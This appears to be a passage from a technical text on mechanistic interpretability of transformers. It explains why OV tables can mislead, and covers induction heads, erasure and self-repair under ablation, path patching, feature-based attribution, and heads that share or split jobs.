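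## How can a correct reconstruction lead to a wrong account of the mechanism?

The value swaps in the early Pythia models showed that the answer depends on what the copying heads read, which no table of weights could have shown. An expanded OV matrix can be correct in every entry and still support only the weakest of the claims that people make about a head. For a head that copies names, these claims are:

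| Claim | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| If the head attends to "Mary", it raises the logit of "Mary" | The OV matrix, the unembedding and a vector to represent "Mary" |
| On this prompt, the head raises the logit of "Mary" | The attention weights, source vectors and normalisation scales from a run |
| The model answers "Mary" because of this head | Runs in which someone changes the head's output and measures the answer |

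The matrix would look the same if the head never attended to a name, or if a later head removed everything the first one wrote. The study of L10H7 therefore needed web text and ablations as well as the table.

### Two mechanisms with the same table

A simple copying head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raises their logits. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Both need an OV circuit that copies, so their OV tables can be almost identical.

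*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce induction. For example, after the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the model should predict "sat" again.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of "sat" attends to "cat" and adds information about "cat" to the residual stream there.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the last token, the second "cat".
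3. It compares this query with the key at every earlier position. The key at "sat" includes the information from step 1, so it matches, and most of the attention goes to "sat".
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies "sat", which raises its logit.

The keys run one token behind the text. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the token before it, the important part of the attention score between destination $i$ and source $j$ is

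$$t_i^\top\, \big(W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E\big)\, t_{j-1}$$

up to normalisation and the usual division by the square root of the head's dimension. The bracket is another vocabulary-by-vocabulary table. For an induction head its diagonal should be large, so that the score rises when the token before the source is the same as the current token. The induction head's own $W_V$ and $W_O$ don't appear, so no summary of its OV circuit could reveal this rule. The previous-token head's OV matrix does appear, but a key matrix reads its output. Multiplying that output by the unembedding would miss its main use.

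Two heads with the same three-token table can favour different tokens on the same prompt. On "A B C A", an induction head that puts 0.9 of its attention on B and 0.1 on C adds $(0, 2.8, 1.2)$ to the logits and favours B. A simple copying head that has learned that C often follows A might reverse the two weights, in which case it would add $(0, 1.2, 2.8)$ and favour C.

In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues therefore checked both circuits. The induction heads stood out because both the OV circuit and the shifted matching table above had strongly positive eigenvalues. The team had first noticed these heads because their keys read so much of the previous-token head's output, but an interaction that large could still have had negative eigenvalues, which would have been evidence against induction. Checking only the OV circuit would have been nearly useless, because most heads in their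 one-layer model also copy, even though that model has no earlier head to shift the keys.

Ordinary text is also a poor test, because "sat" is a plausible word after "cat" whether or not the phrase has appeared before. Olsson and colleagues instead use a repeated sequence of random tokens. No token is a likelier continuation than any other, so a head can predict the second copy only by locating the current token in the first. They define induction heads by this behaviour, partly because eigenvalues are much harder to interpret in large models with MLPs. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads in the two-layer model attend to the start of the text and do nothing.

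### When attention doesn't follow the rule

An informal 2026 study, based on a handful of hand-written prompts, found a head whose table suggests a rule that its attention doesn't follow. The model is a small character-level transformer trained on Nietzsche's writings. One of its 24 heads has a copying score of 0.615, well above the next highest, 0.35. When this head attends to an opening bracket, it raises the logit of a closing bracket. When it attends to a closing bracket, it lowers the logits of both opening and closing brackets. This looks like half of a mechanism for matching brackets.

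To match brackets, the head would also have to attend to whichever bracket is still open, and it doesn't seem to do this. In "A (B (C) D", it attended less to the first opening bracket, which still needs closing, than to the second, which doesn't. It tended to attend to the most recent bracket. On prompts with quotes, the head mostly attended to the character that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, like an induction head, although the table had suggested a rule for pairing quotation marks.

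The head could still help somewhat with brackets. Attending to the most recent bracket works for simple pairs, because an opening bracket raises the logit of the closing bracket and the closing bracket then lowers it. This rule differs from tracking open brackets only when brackets are nested, so prompts with nested brackets are the ones to test. A few examples can show that the head doesn't track open brackets reliably, but not how often its cruder rule helps on real text.

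Attention patterns show which tokens a head attends to, but not what causes it to attend to them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the cause with a method called ACC++. For one head and one pair of tokens, ACC++ splits the attention score into the contributions of all earlier components along each singular direction of the QK matrix. It ranks these contributions by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for the components whose contributions it removed, tracing the circuit backwards from a single run of the model.

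An account of the attention mechanism established on one prompt template may be wrong for another, even though every head's OV matrix is the same in both. On the two-name task, the traced circuits depend heavily on which name comes first in GPT-2 Small, and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. The GPT-2 Small circuits average 85 components and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the tracing method.

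ACC++ supplies much of what an OV table lacks, but it keeps contributions based on their effect on attention, not on the answer. The trace also starts from components that directly affect the logits. If a later component cancels that effect, the trace can correctly explain why a head attends to a token without showing that attending to it helps the model.

### When later heads erase the output

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found cancellation of this kind in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with MLPs and untied embeddings. They tracked how much of each head's output remained in the residual stream at later layers. If $b$ is the head's output and $a$ is the stream, the measure is

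$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the output is still fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the next layer's MLP. It then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in the third layer, which the model's numbering calls layer 2. Six of the eight heads there write in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they remove a median of 90.7% of its output.

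To check that these heads respond to L0H2's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the heads' value inputs and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The ratio after layer 2 was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The erasing heads therefore read L0H2's output through their OV circuits and write back roughly its negative. A table built from token embeddings could easily fail to show this, because the vector these heads erase is another head's output.

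Direct logit attribution gives L0H2 full credit for its output, even if later heads erase it. Over 30 samples of training text, Janiak and colleagues compared this credit with the part of the erasing heads' credit that depends on reading L0H2's output. The correlation was −0.70, and the slope implies that the erasing heads cancel about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

They also wrote four prompts on which the credit is misleading. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution credits L0H2 with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, the credit stayed about the same. L0H2 pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text is about, so it can't be using the cupboard to predict the word. The same replacement strongly affected four other heads with high credit.

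This result also suggests how erasure might work. If L0H2 writes nearly the same vector $b$ at every position, a later head with $W_O W_V\, b = -\alpha b$ removes $\alpha b$ no matter where it attends, because its attention weights sum to 1. It wouldn't need to attend to its own position.

The evidence covers one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues chose the four target words to match the head's output. It still shows that an accurate table and an accurate attention pattern can together give the wrong explanation of a prediction. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, so that a constant push cancels out, and patching activations to include indirect effects.

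### When other components compensate

Removing the head seems the obvious way to find out whether the model needs it. The result can mislead too, as a toy model from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, makes clear. An early component writes $u$, and a later one either erases it or stands ready to replace it:

| Later component | Output of the intact model | Output without the early component |
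|---|---|---|
| Erases what it reads | $u - u = 0$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |
| Writes $u$ if it is missing | $u + 0 = u$ | $0 + u = u$ |

Removing an early component can leave the output unchanged either because a later component erases what the early one wrote, or because a later component acts as a backup and supplies the same output when the early one is missing. The early component contributes nothing to the final output in the first case and all of it in the second. Removing a component measures its total effect, which includes every later response, while direct logit attribution estimates its direct effect, with everything else held fixed.

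McGrath and colleagues saw both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for such backups, though Wang and colleagues had suggested it might cause them in GPT-2.

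Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single heads on general text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect on the correct token. If a head contributes 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found it in many later layers across several model families, but it is usually incomplete and varies greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensates, and removing a helpful head improves the prediction.

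Some of this happens without another component taking over. Removing a head also changes the final normalisation scale, the source of the errors in direct logit attribution, and so rescales what every other component wrote. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the scale by about 2%. The other components' 14.5 grows to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5. More than half of the head's contribution appears to have been restored, although no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat the figure as only a rough guide. They advise against setting a head's output to zero, because this can disturb the scale more than replacing it with the head's output on other text. Researchers can also hold the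 scale fixed to remove the effect.

Some of the remaining repair comes from small groups of neurons in late MLPs. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a neuron that responds to the head's output adds $-0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The neurons involved vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

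### Backup heads in the two-name circuit

The name movers in GPT-2 Small have a correct OV reading and attend to the right name, but they are still hard to assess by removing them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name's lead over the other name, originally 2.57, changes by only 0.28 when all three are removed. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined. Removing heads one at a time therefore misses nearly half of the joint damage.

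McDougall and colleagues traced the compensation to changes in attention:

| Type of head | While the name movers predict a name | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads (L10H7 and L11H10) | Attend to it more and lower its logit | Attend to it less and lower its logit less |
| Backup heads | Attend to it less and raise its logit only a little | Attend to it more and raise its logit more |

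The OV matrices are the same throughout. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task, and most of the rest comes from backups. McDougall and colleagues also removed the right name's unembedding direction from the signal between the name movers and the backups' queries. Most backups responded about as before, so they must read something else that the name movers write. The entry for how much a name mover raises the name would not show that other signal.

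To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect with and without the name movers present, and rank heads by how much it grows when the name movers are removed. Under this method, a known backup outranks a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, against 66.5% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depth, the figure was only about 40%. However, the list of known backups came from similar experiments, so some agreement with it is expected. A stronger result is that the name's lead fell sharply when they removed the name movers and held the top-ranked heads at their original outputs. The method also requires the main heads to be identified first.

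"Backup" suggests a component that switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it was responding all along. In four models that judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carry about half the signal for the verdict. They then varied that signal by a factor $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Within this range, a later component's contribution $E$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

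$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If the component's own contribution is 1 and $\gamma = -1$, it contributes 0 normally, 1 when the signal is removed and 2 when the signal is reversed. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would conclude that a dormant component had become active, even though the same linear equation describes it in both.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. In GPT-2 Small's two-name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. This is reasonable evidence against a special emergency mechanism. But many smooth responses look nearly straight over a short range, and three of the ten heads didn't fit. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of $\gamma$, but not its sign, from how well a component's input weights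 match what the neurons write. The weights therefore help find components that might compensate, but experiments are needed to determine the direction of their response.

The choice of output measure can also reverse a conclusion. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares the drop in the target's raw logit after an ablation with the change in its margin over other logits. In the smallest GPT-2, the two measures differed on whether the ablation helped or hurt in up to 45% of cases. The margin is the right measure because only differences between logits affect the prediction.

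### Testing one route at a time

Ablating a head may change the answer without showing how the head affects it. The head might write directly to the logits, supply another head's values or change where another head attends. Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a second prompt, and the change reaches everything downstream. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends separating these possibilities with path patching, which lets the change reach only one chosen component.

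In the two-name circuit, for example, earlier heads known as S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. A path-specific test of this takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a comparison prompt without a repeated name, and save every component's output.
2. Recompute a name mover's queries on the original prompt, using the S-inhibition head's output from the comparison prompt. Keep its keys and values, and every other component's inputs, as they were.
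3. Insert the name mover's new output into the original run and measure the change in the right name's lead.

If the lead falls, the S-inhibition head affects the lead through the name mover's queries. Making the replacement in the value input instead would test whether the head affects the lead through the name mover's OV circuit. Janiak and colleagues ran this second kind of test when they subtracted from the erasing heads' values.

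A route can also continue through several components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how GPT-2 Small completes a date range with a year later than the starting one. To test whether the attention heads in layer 10 matter through that layer's MLP, it changes two routes together, one from the heads through that MLP to the logits and one that also passes through the MLP in layer 11. Testing only the shorter route would miss any effect that the layer 11 MLP passes on. The replacement text has a starting year ending in 01, so a component that normally favours years after the real start will favour some that are too early.

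Even when a patch is precise, its measured effect can also depend on the state of components that weren't patched. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual patching effect includes interactions with those components. The interactions grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations, and nearly vanish if the model is close to linear between them. This is a good reason to use prompts that differ as little as possible, and to patch components together when one might compensate for another.

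Testing every route this way would take a very large number of runs, so it helps to have a way of proposing candidates that takes little compute. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces credit for a logit backwards through a single run, holding the attention weights and neuron activations fixed. At each head, the credit splits between queries, keys and values. On the two-name task, S-inhibition heads typically ranked first among the attention heads feeding the name movers' queries, but only tenth among those feeding their keys. This matches what Wang and colleagues established by path patching.

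But the ranking left out the first layer, whose components receive high credit on almost any prompt. Chen and colleagues discovered this by repeating the trace on prompts with three different names, which have no repeated name to detect. Heads from the known circuit appeared much less often, with drops of 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6, while the first-layer components appeared about as often as before. They suggest that these components act like a constant bias. For the greater-than task, they had no matched prompt that removes the task, so they couldn't use this comparison to separate constant background from the mechanism.

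## Are single heads and single tokens the right units?

Every table so far describes one head and labels the rows and columns with tokens. Studying single heads makes the results reproducible, because a head's OV matrix is computed directly from the trained weights. It also avoids having to train a second model and account for its errors. Token labels make it clear what each row and column represents, because the model takes tokens as input and scores them as output.

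Practical results also support using heads as units. *HydraHead* (2026) reviews work in which researchers pruned most heads outside a few specialised types and lost almost no quality. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many features of transcoders, which are trained sparse replacements for MLP layers, are essentially the model's own neurons. This is a reason not to abandon a model's original parts too early, although a head is a much larger unit than a neuron.

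Single heads may be the wrong unit, because a head may have several unrelated functions or share one with other heads. Tokens are also questionable labels, because by the middle layers a position can represent concepts that have little to do with its own token.

### Replacing tokens with features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of features and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. For the residual vector at a source position, this gives

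$$x_j = \sum_s a_s v_s + b + \varepsilon$$

where $v_s$ is the direction of feature $s$, $a_s$ is its strength at that position, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part the dictionary misses. Because the OV matrix is linear, it acts on each feature separately. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this to measure how much head $h$ contributes to the link from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ in the next layer:

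$$a_s\, a_t\, A^h_{ij}\, \big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)$$

The bracketed expression is one entry of a new table, with $v_s$ in place of the source token's embedding and $v_t^\top$ in place of the output token's row of $W_U$. Kamath and colleagues link only adjacent layers because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Several heads in the same layer can still share a link.

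The table for a head depends on which features we choose. Suppose the three-token model has features for "A", for "B or C" and for "B rather than C", each of length 1. The head then maps every feature to a multiple of itself, so the table is diagonal, with entries 1.5, 2 and 1, and no longer shows the overlap between B and C that appeared in the token table. Both tables describe the head exactly, so we can't tell from the OV weights alone which set of labels the rest of the model uses.

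*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) applies feature attribution to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool lets users browse a head's attention patterns and break them down into features from a dictionary of 10 million. A complete table of feature pairs for one head would have 100 trillion entries, so the tool analyzes one chosen pair of positions at a time.

One of their heads matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The top QK interaction pairs a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The top OV interaction is simpler and links a feature for "the current token is a line break" to one for "predict a line break", as in a head that does literal induction. All the flexibility is in the QK circuit. A token table would probably have described this head's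 OV circuit well without showing that the head matches rhymes.

Token labels also fail to explain some of another head's attention. The head was tested on 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities is foreign. 98% of the time, it attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But in ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. For the other 51 African countries they tried, the median attention was 0.27.

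No column for "a" could contain any of this. The experiment tested only the head's keys, although its values come from the same vector.

Heads still matter after switching to features. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku 3.5 whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both cases, fairly generic features at "banana" fed into the answer. They led to a feature for plausible properties in the yellow case and to one for discordant statements in the red case. Two different groups of heads carried these links. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits and the other when it doesn't, and their OV circuits convert the information there into opposite verdicts. Replacing yellow with red in these heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Knowing which head carried the information was essential here,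 and adding all the heads together had hidden it.

Features introduce errors that tokens don't have. The dictionary misses part of every vector, and in a multiple-choice example this prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing how the model had recognised the right answer. Feature directions also overlap, unlike the perpendicular singular vectors in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. Suppose a head connects feature $s$ to feature $t$ with a weight of 1. If two other features have cosine similarities of 0.3 with $s$ and $t$ respectively, the table gives that pair a weight of $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, even if the model makes no use of the connection. With millions of features, there can be many such entries. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call them interference weights and consider them a central problem in moving from explaining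 single examples to reading the weights as a whole. Looking at a single example avoids much of the problem, because most features are inactive in it.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) keeps the single head as its unit but describes the head's inputs and outputs as features rather than tokens.

### One head with several jobs

Luger and colleagues also looked again at an early head that was already known for helping to measure the width of a line of text. It turned out to do three unrelated things:

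- The tokeniser splits a year like 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- In a long word such as "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".
- It attends from one line break to an earlier one, which is the behaviour already known.

They looked for the directions in which the head's queries, keys and outputs each varied most. In all three sets of vectors, the three behaviours formed separate clusters.

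The three behaviours are a bigger problem for summaries of the head than for its OV table. In the table, each behaviour has its own columns because the three start from different source tokens. A copying score, however, averages over the whole vocabulary, and a label taken from one behaviour is wrong for the other two.

Feature attribution gave an incomplete account of the same head. For individual years, it paired a key feature for "1" with a query feature for the three-digit ending, which suggests a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit, and neither explains it. An attribution breaks down one attention score on one example, so finding where a rule stops requires a sweep of this kind.

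How common are heads with several jobs? Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. At each position they joined the averaged value vectors of every head in a layer into one long vector, just before $W_O$, and trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild it. Each feature direction is then a stack of slices, one per head. If $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, the head's share of the feature is

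$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

They read the ten features with the largest shares for each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. L10H2, for example, had features for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses. They checked this head without the dictionary, using test prompts for each task. On both tasks, removing L10H2 raised the loss more than removing any other head in its layer.

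The 90% figure is rough because it depends on what a reader counts as related. The score is also flawed because it measures lengths in the value space, where an invertible matrix $\Gamma$ can stretch a head's slice without changing what the head does. Multiplying each slice by that head's $W_O$ before measuring would fix the score, but dictionary training would still depend on the stretch.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from attention alone. It sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by operation, excluding "sink" tokens, which absorb unneeded attention. The median head's main operation accounts for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. A finer list of operations would lower that share, so it doesn't show how many jobs a head has, but few heads perform only one of the listed operations.

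Attention-output dictionaries can also show contributions that a table with vocabulary tokens for rows can't represent, such as "this is a repeated name whose first mention followed 'and'". In the two-name circuit, early heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but Wang and colleagues had left open what that signal was. Kissane and colleagues found three features in layer 5 that fire on a repeated name according to whether its first mention came before or after "and". To test this, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the name's second mention with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra text, but the same order around "and". The model kept 93% of the right name's lead, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

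The dictionary reconstructs the layer imperfectly. In GPT-2 Small, the reconstructions recover between 76% and 99% of the difference in loss between the intact model and one with the layer's output set to zero. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that these outputs also have a low-rank structure, which makes dictionaries harder to train. Another drawback of joining the heads is that a single feature can mix them. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) avoids this by training a separate encoder for each head, but an encoder trained on only one head can't detect a feature that exists only in a combination of heads.

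It can be hard to tell whether a head has one job or many. Kamath and colleagues had described a head in Haiku 3.5 that picks the answer to multiple-choice questions. But Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions in the text that activated it most. The OV circuit always copied content from the attended position. The QK circuit matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce such content, whether in a quiz, a sentiment label or a dialogue.

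Each setting involved different features. These were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together, which suggests that the head treats them as the same. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, with no clusters. Luger and colleagues lean towards calling this one job, but say they have no description precise enough to test against every example, so a few consistent cases can't settle the question.

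### One job shared between heads

Two heads can divide a job so that neither one's OV circuit makes sense alone, as in Adhikari's six-name models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes small one-layer models trained on patterns such as "0 … 1 → 4" and "0 … 2 → 5". In the first, 4 follows 1 if a 0 has appeared earlier. A single head that attends back to 0 can't learn both patterns because its OV circuit has only one column for 0, the same problem as with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When there were more such patterns than heads, the trained models spread each pattern over at least two heads. The team called this attention-head superposition.

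Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how two heads can solve the task. The first always attends to the current token and predicts whatever would follow if 0 were present. The second attends to 0 if it can find one, and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels the first head. If each effect has a size of 5, the logit of 4 changes like this:

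| Prompt | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| 3 … 1 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

The answer depends on the 0, but the first head never attends to it and the second head's column for it is empty. Read separately, the tables show one head that predicts 4 after every 1 and another that suppresses 4. Finding the rule requires adding the heads' outputs and accounting for where the second head attends. Trained models are messier than this example and divide the patterns between the heads.

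Two heads are enough for many of these patterns, so the model isn't fitting in more tasks than it has room for. Anthropic therefore doubted that "superposition" was the right word for the example. The mistake shows that a computation can look spread out just because nobody has understood it yet.

A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), does pack five jobs into two heads. Each job $k$ has its own attention pattern $A_k$ and OV matrix $W_k$. The model learns a weight $m_{hk}$ for how much of job $k$ goes into head $h$, and uses the same weights to mix the patterns and the matrices. Writing $m_k$ for the pair of weights that belongs to job $k$, the output for a set of token vectors $X$ (before a final step that sets negative numbers to zero) is

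$$\sum_h \Big(\sum_k m_{hk} A_k\Big) X \Big(\sum_l m_{hl} W_l\Big)^{\!\top} = \sum_{k,l} (m_k \cdot m_l)\; A_k X W_l^\top$$

The terms with $k = l$ correspond to the five jobs. The others are errors, in which one job's attention feeds another job's OV matrix. The errors would vanish if the five vectors $m_k$ were mutually perpendicular, but at most two nonzero vectors in a plane can be. For example, five unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle give error weights of 0.31 for neighbouring pairs and −0.81 for the other pairs.

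Such errors do little harm if they are rare. When attention and OV matrices are sparse, one job seldom attends to a token that contains something another job's matrix reads. This fits the experiment, where the packing tended to disappear once the OV matrices were dense. When jobs are packed, each head's OV matrix blends several jobs and each job is split over both heads, so no single head's OV circuit accounts for any one output. The toy model has an advantage over a real transformer because it is given the attention patterns and can mix them with negative weights, whereas a real head's attention can't be negative.

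In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a sparse replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer language model. Each of its 100,000 features uses its own weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. They treat this as moderate evidence for superposition. The extra flexibility of combining heads would bring some improvement even without superposition, but it wouldn't obviously make the features easier to interpret.

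Even a layer may be too small a unit. A dictionary trained on the values of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries to reach the same overall error.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at any position. Each small head has an OV matrix of rank one, so every column of its expanded table is a multiple of the same list of logit changes, which makes the table easy to read. In Pythia-160M, about a quarter of the small heads draw on several of the original heads. One small head that predicts a repeat of "you" is split almost equally between two induction heads in the same layer.

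He et al. found a group of units in Llama-3.1 8B that work on sums. For "36+62=", one unit responds if the first number is between 27 and 43, another if that number's last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 passes all three tests. An original head's table would mix such tests together.

But the small heads are trained to imitate the layer they replace, with eight times as many parameters, and matching its output doesn't prove that they work the same way inside. They are also assumed to be rank one, which splits a general copying head into separate copiers for "you", for last names and so on. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a preferred number of OV dimensions per behaviour and found a smooth spread instead.

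### Splitting the weights instead

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid imitation by dividing up the model's own weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model as a sum of rank-one parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each part reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is whatever is left over, so the sum is exact. There are endlessly many ways to split a matrix like this. Training looks for a split in which the model needs only a few parts at a time:

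1. A second network gives each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every position.
2. A mask between $g$ and 1 multiplies each part. A part with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between.
3. A search looks for the allowed masks that change the model's predictions most.
4. Training adjusts the parts and their importance to limit that change, while keeping as few parts important as possible.

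The search matters because parts can cancel. If two parts write opposite vectors, removing both changes nothing, so a simpler test would make both look unimportant. The search can reveal this mistake by removing only one of them.

The final decomposition has about 10,000 parts, and the model needs an average of 205 at any position. With all the parts on and $\Delta$ left out, the loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the parts with some importance raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. A search for harmful combinations of the parts labelled unimportant raises the KL divergence from the original predictions to 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that these parts can still severely distort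 the predictions.

One advantage over dictionaries is that the method uses nearly the same number of parts even when it has room for more. Trained MLP replacements on the same model kept splitting their features into narrower ones as their dictionaries grew.

A part can cover several heads, because each weight matrix stacks all the heads in a layer. In the second layer, every query and key part has some weight in more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues consider that weak evidence by itself, so they ran an ablation. Removing one query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part made no visible difference. A single part thus controls previous-token attention across the layer. By contrast, a query part that responds to phrases like "it is" and "there is" sits mainly in one head, with a smaller share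 in a second.

Bushnaq and colleagues examined whether several heads that attend to the same token carry the same information from it. They compared the subspaces that the heads read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. The subspaces the heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly less, and those they write to overlapped about as much or slightly more. The heads therefore seem to carry mostly different information from the previous token. The differences from chance are small, and Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence weak.

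The heads may share the computation in this way because each head in this model has only 128 dimensions and can read at most 128 of the stream's 768. Five of the six heads in the layer seem to take part at least weakly, and together they could read up to 640. Their attention patterns differ, so adding their tables would not describe the group exactly.

This comparison still treats each head's OV matrix as a whole. The decomposition allows a finer one, by the same algebra that Bushnaq and colleagues use for the QK circuit. Let $u^h_{V,c}$ be the section of a value part that belongs to head $h$, and $v^h_{O,d}$ the matching section of an output part. Leaving out the remainders $\Delta$,

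$$W_O^h W_V^h = \sum_{c,d} u_{O,d}\, \big(v^h_{O,d} \cdot u^h_{V,c}\big)\, v_{V,c}^\top$$

Each term reads one direction and writes another, and the number in the middle shows how strongly head $h$ connects them. Adding these numbers over heads with the same attention pattern would give the group's connection strength. The decomposition leaves the embedding and unembedding matrices intact, so multiplying $u_{O,d}$ by $W_U$ would still turn each write direction into a list of tokens.
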